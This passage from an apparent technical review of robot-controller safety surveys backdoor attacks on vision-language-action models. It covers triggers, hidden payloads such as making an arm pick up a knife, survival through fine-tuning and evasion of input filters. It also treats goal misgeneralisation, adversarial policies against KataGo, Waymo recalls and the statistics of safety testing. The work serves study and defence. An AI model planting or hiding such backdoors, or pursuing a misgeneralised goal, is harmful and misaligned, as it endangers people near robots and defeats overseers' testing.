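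BackdoorVLA, an attack by Li and colleagues, makes a robot carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker when a particular object is in view and the instruction contains a particular phrase. This is much harder than causing a failure. Averaged over three models in simulation, the attack worked in 58.4% of triggered trials. It worked more often with the phrase alone (66.7%) and less often with the object alone (46.2%). On a physical arm, the robot performed the chosen sequence in 50% of triggered trials and its proper task in 60% of ordinary ones. Li and colleagues report no comparable result for an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear whether the backdoor or the difficulty of the task caused the failures in ordinary trials.

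An and colleagues returned to causing failures but made both the trigger and the payload less conspicuous. The trigger is the state of an ordinary object or something in the background, and one version of the payload makes the arm narrowly miss its target. They also tested the attack on a physical arm and say that the arm failed consistently when the trigger was present, but they give no rates.

*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker choose which error the robot makes: closing the gripper too early, grasping beside the object, letting go too early or releasing the object in the wrong place. A harmless-looking phrase at the start of the instruction selects the error. An attack counts as successful only if the gripper opens or closes within a set tolerance of the position the attacker chose, which is a stricter test than counting failed tasks. The tables don't include the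 rate at which an unpoisoned robot would pass this test by accident.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of the demonstrations so that, when a particular object is present, the robot picks it up and puts it on a plate, even though it was instructed to do something else. Across four models and four groups of tasks, the attack succeeded in 78.2% of triggered trials, compared with 15.5% for the better of two earlier attacks. This comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. Li and colleagues measured 61.1% for BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA with 2% of the data poisoned, while Huang and colleagues got 10.6% from their own adaptation of it with 1% poisoned and a different target task. The lower poisoning rate may not explain all of that difference.

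The success rates in the table measure different things, so the fourth column matters as much as the fifth. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster variant of OpenVLA with continuous output, and π0.5 is the successor to π0. Each range spans task groups, payloads or triggers, except in the row for four models, where it spans the models' averages.

| Study | Model and setting | Trigger | Counted as success | Attack success | Clean success (unpoisoned model) |
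|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | OpenVLA, simulation | Patch or object | Failure, by the formula above | 96.1–98.3% | 93.3–100% (95.0–98.3%) |
| Li and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulation | Object and phrase | Chosen sequence | 75.4% | 87.6% (–) |
| Li and colleagues | π0-fast, physical arm | Object and phrase | Chosen sequence | 50% | 60% (–) |
| An and colleagues | π0, simulation | Object state or background | Any failure | 57.8–100% | 79.1–98.8% (85.2–98.8%) |
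| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, simulation | Phrase | Chosen handling error | 87.2–99.4% | 92.4–98.8% (94.5–98.4%) |
| Liu and colleagues | π0.5, physical arm | Phrase | Chosen handling error | 93.3–100% | 93.3–100% (96.7–100%) |
| Huang and colleagues | Four models, simulation | Object | Chosen task | 75.3–80.3% | 72.2–93.2% (76.5–97.1%) |
| Huang and colleagues | π0.5, physical arm | Object | Chosen task | 57.5% | 60.0% (62.5%) |

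Counting every task failure as a successful attack inflates the attack success rate when the robot is already unreliable. When Huang and colleagues put their trigger object in front of an unpoisoned OpenVLA, the model failed 56% of the long tasks, so this measure would give a model with no backdoor an attack success rate of 56%.

Counting only the trials in which the robot completes the attacker's task understates the danger, because a movement that falls short of the attacker's goal could still hurt someone beside the robot. On the physical arm, the 1% attack made the arm complete the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials, but made it fail its proper task in 72. In simulation, even the weaker attacks nearly always sent the arm towards the trigger object, and most of them failed later, while the arm was grasping, carrying or releasing it.

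The physical trials are also small. Huang and colleagues compared 48 successes out of 80 with 50 out of 80, and Liu and colleagues ran 30 trials per condition. This is enough to show that the attacks work on real arms, but not that a backdoor leaves ordinary performance untouched, since a loss of several percentage points would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

### Everyday objects make poor test targets

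A tester is less likely to notice a trigger in a camera image or a training recording if it is an ordinary kitchen object rather than a strange printed pattern. *TMT* (2026) shows a robot that has been told to put a carrot in a pot. When another vegetable is on the table, the robot instead picks up a knife and moves it towards the middle of the workspace. The second vegetable is the trigger, and someone reviewing the scene beforehand would have no reason to remove it.

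Testing a robot with the right object may not reveal a backdoor either. An and colleagues trained a backdoor that is triggered when a household object is upside down. Nearly every task failed with the object upside down, at each of the three places in the scene where they put it. Only about 10% failed with it upright or on its side, so a tester who left it upright would have seen a normal result and ruled the object out.

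The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Suppose a kitchen contains 30 objects, each of which can be in three states. For one instruction, testing every object in every state once takes 90 trials, and testing every pair of objects in every combination of states takes 3,915. Testing the pairs with ten instructions takes 39,150. These totals don't include variations in clothing, lighting or the wording of the instruction.

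Trigger phrases are easier to control than trigger objects, at least in a factory. If operators choose from a fixed list of instructions, an attacker can't add an extra phrase, though one of the listed instructions could itself be the trigger. Rewording instructions is a less reliable defence. When Liu and colleagues replaced one word of each trigger phrase with a synonym, attack success fell by only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points.

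### A payload that looks like clumsiness

Robots driven by vision-language-action models drop and miss objects even without a backdoor. In trials by Huang and colleagues, the unpoisoned π0.5 failed 30 of its 80 tasks on the physical arm. One more missed grasp is therefore very weak evidence that a model has a backdoor.

The payload would be hard to notice even in a much more reliable robot. If the robot fails 5% of its tasks for ordinary reasons and meets the trigger once in a thousand tasks, the backdoor causes only about one failure in fifty. A maintenance team that investigated a few failures at random would probably find worn gripper fingers, bad lighting or no clear cause.

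Checks on the robot's movement work better against crude payloads than subtle ones. An and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any movement ending too far from the target. With the limit at 10 cm, attack success fell from 100% to 17.8% for a payload that drives the arm into a fixed pose, but only to 82.2% for one that makes the arm narrowly miss. The filter also needs the target's position, which a simulator supplies exactly but a real robot has to estimate, possibly with the same cameras the model uses.

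Planted errors may be detectable because they are too regular. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the gripper nearly always opened or closed close to the same chosen offset, whereas natural misses should scatter more widely. An operator who logs the gripper's position, the camera images and the full instruction for every failure could look for such clusters. None of these studies tried this, and an attacker who expected the check could add some scatter. The check would still take little effort, and the same log would help with ordinary faults.

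### Fine-tuning and other attempted defences

Buyers normally fine-tune a downloaded model on their own tasks. In these studies, fine-tuning weakened backdoors but did not reliably remove them. An and colleagues found that after 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, attack success fell from 100% to 67.7% in one group of tasks and from 73.3% to 55.6% in another. Huang and colleagues found that it fell from 86.4% to 73.4% after 5,000 steps. Ordinary success in their test also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the decline may be a general loss of skill. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a test.

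In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show that a backdoor mostly survives fine-tuning if it is planted in the parts of a model that change little. They compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that the parts that process images and language change 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. They planted a backdoor in the stable parts of a base model, then fine-tuned the model on different, clean tasks, as a buyer would. Afterwards, the attack succeeded on average 95.3% of the time in LIBERO and 79.8% on a physical arm. Task success without the trigger was 95.0% in LIBERO, against 96.4% for an unpoisoned model.

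The same experiments contradict *BadVLA*, which claims that its backdoor withstands fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with that backdoor and measured an average attack success of only 31.7%. They argue that the earlier attack works only if the attacker can influence the buyer's fine-tuning. They had a rival method to promote, but their account is plausible because the original training procedure keeps the image-processing part frozen, and a buyer doesn't have to do the same. Still, fine-tuning did not fully remove the backdoor. With the trigger in view, the fine-tuned robot completed 54% to 68% of its tasks, compared with at least 93% for an unpoisoned one.

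Filtering the inputs did little to stop the attacks. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the images, attack success stayed at about 75%. A language model that screened the instructions reduced it to 54.7%. Putting protective text in front of each instruction reduced it to zero, but the robot then failed every ordinary task. Attack success was still 75.2% when Huang and colleagues compressed the images and 72.6% when they blurred them, which is unsurprising because a mug is still recognisable when blurred.

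Screening did even worse against the phrases Liu and colleagues used. ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a sentence less natural, altered the trigger in 4 of 148 instructions at its default setting. It also altered 29 of 37 clean instructions. A current language model, prompted to judge whether each instruction had been tampered with, classified all 185 as clean. The text contained no evidence of tampering, since the phrases are ordinary English and only the robot's response to them is abnormal.

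Defences built for these models are recent. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors the model's internal uncertainty while the robot runs. *TMT* reports preliminary results for cleaning three backdoored models, which afterwards completed between 91.8% and 94.6% of ordinary tasks. Those figures do not show whether the triggers still work.

### How few poisoned recordings are enough

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number was about the same for the largest model as for the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. If this holds generally, adding clean data doesn't prevent a backdoor, and a percentage limit on poisoned data can seem safe when it isn't.

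The figure of 250 means little for robots, since it would be half of the 500 demonstrations in a group of ten LIBERO tasks. On their physical arm, Huang and colleagues used two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks, alongside 200 clean ones per task. That is only eight poisoned recordings in total, but each contains many images and commands, and the attacker also controlled the training and could tailor the trigger object to the model.

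The tailored object seems to have contributed most. In one simulated test, the attack succeeded 20.4% of the time with an untreated object and the full training method, 68.8% with a tailored object and simpler training, and 86.4% with a tailored object and the full method. An outsider who only contributes recordings might therefore get quite far by designing the object against a public model, though the study didn't test an attacker with no control over training.

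The language models' payload was also simple, because they only had to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. The nearest equivalent in a robot is a failed task. Steering an arm through a grasp, a lift and a placement requires the right command at each stage, and the share of poisoned data is a poor predictor of whether a model learns to do this. Liu and colleagues used a basic training method to plant the early-closing error with different shares of poisoned data. Attack success was 82.4% at a share of 0.3, fell to 10.2% at 0.5 and rose again to 86.8% at 0.7.

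These robot studies varied the share of demonstrations that were poisoned. Testing whether the language-model result carries over to robots would require keeping the number of poisoned demonstrations fixed while adding clean ones. Until someone does this, buyers have no tested basis for assuming that a large dataset makes a small number of unvetted recordings safe.

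## Failures on rare inputs that nobody planted

A controller can behave dangerously on a rare input even if its buyer vets every recording, rebuilds the simulator and checks every signature. Training can leave such a trigger without anyone planting it, in at least three ways: the data may hardly cover some situations, a cue may have coincided with the goal throughout training, or an opponent may steer the machine into states that no ordinary run would reach. ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving functions, calls the circumstances that set off such failures "triggering conditions".

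### Thin data

Training usually minimises an average error over all examples, so a mistake in a rarely recorded situation barely affects the result. Suppose one example in 10,000 shows a robot on a wet ramp, and the controller's error there is 100 times its error elsewhere. If the error elsewhere is 1, the average is

$$0.9999 \cdot 1 + 0.0001 \cdot 100 = 1.0099$$

The failure on the ramp raises the average by about 1%, which is easy to miss given the variation between training runs. The controller still outputs a command on the ramp, extrapolated from dry floors, and nothing in the command marks it as unreliable.

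More examples from the ramp would probably help, but someone has to notice that they are missing. The shop robot has five input numbers, so an engineer can divide the input space into cells and count the examples in each. There is no such obvious way to divide the space of camera images.

### A cue that coincided with the goal

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the experimenters then moved it to random places. The trained agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation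 but serve a different goal from the one its developers intended.

In every training level, running to the right and going to the coin earned the same reward, so training did not favour going to the coin. Adding more levels of the same kind doesn't change this. In the follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent trained on 100,000 levels and still learned the wrong goal. Varying the coin's position worked much better. When a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. This small variation was enough because the two behaviours no longer always earned the same reward. But a developer has to know which coincidence to remove, and real recordings contain a great many.

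The 2023 follow-up also reports an agent that reached the right goal by continuing to learn in the changed levels, without receiving any reward there. On a real machine, this would change the controller after someone had approved it, so the approval would lose much of its value.

A warehouse robot trained where a lamp always hung above the loading dock might learn to drive to the lamp instead of the dock. It would pass every test in that warehouse. If someone moved the lamp, the robot would drive smoothly to the wrong place, so a monitor for erratic movement wouldn't catch the failure.

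### States that only an opponent would produce

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents to make simulated robots fail. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner had practised against earlier versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. The team froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. This blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. The new blocker won 86% of the contests, compared with 47% for a normal one.

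Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. The runner failed because of what it observed. When the team replaced the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values, it beat the fallen blocker in 99% of contests. But the same change made it lose 78% of contests against the normal blocker, which is a serious drawback to removing the vulnerable input.

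Retraining the runner against both blockers cut the fallen blocker's win rate to about 10%, although the normal blocker now won 57% of the time. The team then trained another blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. Unlike the first, it won through physical contact, by lying in the runner's path and tripping it.

The attack was also weaker when the robots had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the opponent having fewer joint positions to vary, 15 instead of 24. This may be right, but four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

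All of this was in simulation with 2019 methods, and the victims weren't especially strong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any human. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

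Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the team blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, the same adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training took. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. Amateur players beat this adversary easily, so it hasn't become good at Go.

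KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested later versions. The table shows how well ring attacks worked when the adversary was retrained for each hardened version.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before hardening | 4,096 | 97.3% |
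| 2022, before hardening | 10,000,000 | 72% (50 games) |
| May 2023, hardened | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, hardened | 100,000 | 17.5% (40 games) |
| December 2023, hardened further | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows don't form a clean trend, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. But hardening clearly worked against the attack it was aimed at. Before it was retrained, the original ring adversary won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version, even when that version used only 32 visits per move. After each round of hardening, though, training the adversary further produced another ring attack that worked. Wang and colleagues think that much more hardening might eventually make new attacks impractical to find, but it hadn't done so by May 2024.

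KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A monitor that relies on a controller's own confidence could likewise give almost no warning of a failure.

Playing Go differs from controlling a machine in most respects, and few factory robots face an opponent trying to make them fail. Cars and robots in public places are more exposed, since anyone nearby can influence what their sensors pick up.

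### Two recalls of driverless cars

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 3,067 self-driving vehicles that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and it could make a car move off if the car calculated that it might be in the way of the bus it was waiting for.

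This feature was older than the fault, which appeared only with a software release of August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. That change to another part of the software made the feature dangerous, so earlier tests of the feature were now little evidence that it was safe.

According to the filing, Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025, and its engineers found the mechanism in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By 17 November, every affected car had new software that no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

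In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update was an adequate remedy, because most of the recorded incidents had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved the behaviour further and had received no citations since March.

At least one of the later cases involved a human error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US transport accident investigators (NTSB), describes a car in Austin that stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

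The other recall concerns motorway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. According to the filing, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo suspended motorway driving, then updated 3,871 vehicles in June to recognise such zones better and slow down when one might be present.

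Twelve of these thirteen events fell on two days. Every car runs the same software, so one unusual closure can make several of them fail on the same day. An average rate per mile does not show these clusters.

The problem came back here too. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways on 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped motorway trips nationwide and filed a new recall, but had not finished a remedy by the end of the month. The repeated repairs resemble the hardening of KataGo, but the public records don't show whether the same fault returned or a different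 one appeared.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car had been obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. An officer directing traffic and a blocked view are both ordinary events, but they can act as a sequential trigger when one follows the other.

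The school-bus and July construction-zone filings don't support citing either recall as a failure of machine learning. Neither filing attributes the fault to a learned component, and the field for describing the cause is empty in both. A learned component may well have been involved, since developers commonly use neural networks to predict other road users and recognise cones, but the priority rules could equally be hand-written code.

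### How planted and unplanted triggers compare

How often an unplanted trigger occurs depends on the inputs the system receives in use, whereas an attacker can choose a planted trigger that ordinary use almost never produces. This difference is less clear when the system faces an opponent, who can produce an unplanted trigger deliberately. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. After they published, players could create the ring positions whenever they wanted.

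Once someone has found an unplanted trigger, they may be able to supply it at will, just as an attacker can supply a planted one. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Wet ramps are harder to produce on purpose, and school buses appear on the road without anyone arranging it.

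Comparing a network with a clean copy will expose any changes an attacker made to the finished weights, but when nobody planted the trigger, there is no clean copy. Wang and colleagues found a few channels in KataGo's network whose values changed sharply when they broke the ring by altering a single stone, but they already knew what to look for. Gleave and colleagues found that the fallen blocker produced unusual values inside the runner's network. A monitor could check for such values during operation without knowing the trigger in advance, though harmless unfamiliar inputs would also set it off.

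More training data helps against unplanted triggers if it covers inputs that were rare in the original data or includes counterexamples to a misleading coincidence in it. It is much less reliable against planted triggers, and some backdoors in robot models have survived fine-tuning on clean data. Training a replacement from scratch removes a planted backdoor if its source is gone, but an unplanted trigger may return because separately developed programs can share it. For example, human players have used the ring attack successfully against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

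Signatures and provenance records are therefore mainly useful against sabotage. Directed search for failures, proofs about the states the closed loop can reach, and limits on commands during operation can help against both kinds of trigger, because none of them depends on how the fault arose. Restricting where a machine may operate can also help against both. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected floodwater on a 40 mph road in April 2026, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo excluded times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, although it had no final remedy. Such a restriction depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. In May, according to CBS News, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

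## What testing can and cannot bound

Excluding flooded roads only helps against a danger that someone has already identified. For unidentified dangers, the person approving a controller relies largely on tests, and the best possible result is a long record without a failure.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a controller fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is then (1−p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains satisfies

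$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can put the failure probability below about 0.1%. Asking for 99% confidence raises the bound to 4.6/n, and a single failure in the record raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% confidence level means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that this system is good enough, which also depends on what the tester knew before the test.

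Independent trials are hard to get. The shop robot computes a command every 0.2 seconds, so 3,000 consecutive commands cover ten minutes of a single drive, most of it in nearly identical situations. Trials can also share a condition that nobody thought to vary. A Newag train could have made any number of journeys in June without meeting the reported date condition. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that treating successive decisions of a car's safety monitor as independent is at best an approximation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out what a tester can still claim without independence.

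The bound also requires that the trials follow the operational profile, that the tester recognise every failure, and that the controller stay the same.

Showing that a system meets a target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour takes 3/10⁻⁸, or 300 million, failure-free hours, which is about 34,000 years for one machine. A fleet of 3,871 cars, the number in Waymo's June recall, would have to drive day and night for almost nine years without a failure or a software update. Testing is much more practical for modest targets. For 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, 30,000 hours are enough, and ten machines can complete them in about four months.

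### Can anything shorten the test?

Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software failures look random from the outside because inputs arrive unpredictably, so the formula above applies even though software doesn't wear out. They also considered running many copies at once, which doesn't shorten testing enough. If the allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before one of them failed.

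Another shortcut is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and at ten inputs a second the last one alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

Engineers can also run three separately written programs and use the majority output. If each fails independently on one input in a million, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are very rare takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely. Separately trained controllers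 may also share a weakness, as the Go programs beaten by the ring attack did.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with the test results. With a prior meant to represent ignorance about the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is

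$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting t = t₀ gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, which is far short of 300 million hours.

A stronger prior gives a stronger conclusion, but the added strength comes mostly from what the assessor already believed, not from the tests. In one example, an assessor wants to conclude after 1,000 hours without failure that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have believed before testing that the chance was about 46%.

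Their account of debugging also explains why triggers go undetected in long tests. Faults that often cause errors are found early, so the ones that remain rarely cause them. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A narrow trigger is this kind of fault, but someone may have chosen how often it activates.

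Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concede that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but this leaves doubt about the test equipment and the oracle, the part of the test that decides whether an output is correct. This matters for learned controllers because a simulator can leave out the camera effects or floor markings that trigger a backdoor. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, since the reliability that can be claimed depends on the system and the evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

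### What earlier evidence can contribute

The most useful reply to this pessimism is conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, and with few or no failures in the data, arbitrary details of that distribution can decide the result. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious target ε, and the method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement. With no failures in n miles, confidence that the rate is below a claimed limit p is at least

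$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The least favourable prior puts the good systems exactly at the target and the bad ones just above the limit, where they are hardest to distinguish from acceptable ones by testing.

Zhao and colleagues use a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers in 2013. To claim that a self-driving car is at least this safe, the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, which is more than the bound requires with no prior.

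A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The confident assessor starts at 9 to 1, so 69 million miles only have to roughly double the odds, and most of the final confidence comes from the prior. The sceptical assessor starts at 1 to 9, so the miles have to raise the odds by a factor of 171. The method never supports a claim better than ε, however long the test.

The method's value therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest doing so with historical records of similar systems, or with a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. For backdoors, the historical record is nearly useless, since few operators have looked for them. A verified component that limits the controller's commands is a much better justification, because it works whether or not the controller has a backdoor.

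A software update weakens the evidence from earlier testing. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles and its maker then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further road tests. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more failure-free miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The 80% figure is higher than the first version's 69 million because the assessor's strong prior applied only to that version. Waymo's school-bus recall suggests that 99% may be too high even for updates that look unrelated to safety. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a vehicle that moves to a new area, and gives its earlier record partial weight.

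The quality of the records also matters. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. They show that if the monitor's log counts failures without separating needless interventions from missed dangers, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to use the data cautiously. A safe stop also doesn't prove that stopping was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened.

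### The shop robot at random

The published trigger for the robot with the second network is a 20 by 20 cm square at the charging point. If the shop floor measures 4 by 4 m, a position drawn at random has a 0.25% chance (0.04/16) of falling inside the square, and about 1,200 draws give a 95% chance of at least one hit.

The narrower triggers that Younesi and colleagues mention are much harder to hit. Suppose the trigger also requires a heading within a particular 10-degree window and a goal in one particular 20 by 20 cm cell. The probability becomes

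$$\frac{1}{400}\cdot\frac{1}{36}\cdot\frac{1}{400} \approx 1.7\cdot 10^{-7}$$

or 1 in 5.76 million, and a 95% chance of a hit takes about 17 million draws. At one minute each on a physical robot, the tests would last 33 years.

In software, an ordinary computer can run the same 17 million draws in well under an hour, because each draw only means giving the network five numbers and reading two wheel speeds. The tester can check these speeds against the original hand-written rule, which gives the correct ones. A regular grid is better than random draws. With points 20 cm and 10 degrees apart, it needs only 5.76 million tests, and at least one point must fall inside any trigger of this size and shape. A smaller trigger could lie between the points, and each extra condition on the trigger multiplies the number of tests needed. If the previous goal also had to lie in one particular cell, random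 testing would need about 7 billion draws. For a controller with a camera, the tester usually has neither a manageable grid nor a rule that gives the right answer.

Knowing the robot's task helps far more than adding random draws. One docking run reaches the published square, while random sampling takes about 1,200 draws. If the trigger also needs a particular heading, and the goal is the charger, 36 docking runs from evenly spaced directions would probably cover it. So a list of everything the robot does in a normal week is a good start for a test plan. The list won't cover a trigger that requires the robot to pass the charger on its way to a goal somewhere else.

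### Importance sampling

Random testing wastes most of its trials on situations where nothing is likely to go wrong. Importance sampling moves the trials towards suspicious situations and corrects the result for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability density of a situation x in the operational profile. The tester chooses another distribution q that makes suspicious situations more frequent, draws n situations from it, and runs the controller in each. A failure in situation xᵢ counts as f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) instead of 1. The estimated failure probability is

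$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every situation in which the controller could fail.

A tester who suspects the charger can draw half the robot's positions from a one-metre square around it and half from the whole floor. This raises the chance of hitting the trigger on each draw from 0.25% to 2.125%, so 140 draws are about as likely to hit it at least once as 1,200 draws from the whole floor. To correct for the oversampling, the tester counts each failure as 0.118 of a failure, and the estimated failure rate still averages 0.25%.

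The saving depends on guessing the trigger's location correctly. If the trigger lies outside the suspected square, only half the draws can find it, and the tester needs about 2,400. Draws outside the square also have a weight of 2, so after n draws without a failure, the tester can only bound the failure rate for the whole floor at 6/n, twice the ordinary bound.

Testers of self-driving cars often use a computer to improve q, the distribution from which they sample test scenes. In the cross-entropy method, the computer simulates a batch of scenes, keeps those that came closest to a collision, shifts q towards them and repeats. Salako and Muhammad list importance sampling and this method among the ways to reach rare, safety-critical scenes faster, but they note that such approaches typically need validated models of the traffic or other detailed inputs. If the model of ordinary traffic is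 wrong, f and every weight calculated from it will be wrong too.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest way to make a system fail, without estimating how often it fails. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) poses this as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, with aₜ for what the surroundings do at step t, sₜ for the state of the simulation and E for the set of failure states, the search solves

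$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the procedure as a loop. A search program called the solver picks an action for the surroundings, such as making a pedestrian speed up or adding a small error to a sensor reading. The simulator carries out the action, lets the system under test respond, and returns how likely the action was and whether a failure has occurred. The solver calculates a reward from these results and, over many runs, uses reinforcement learning to learn which actions lead to likely failures. It doesn't need access to the internal workings of the simulator or the controller.

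The reward has to guide the solver before it has found any failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), a run that ends without a failure receives a reward of −d, where d is the system's distance from failure. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a constant penalty for such runs, plus an optional score that ranks them.

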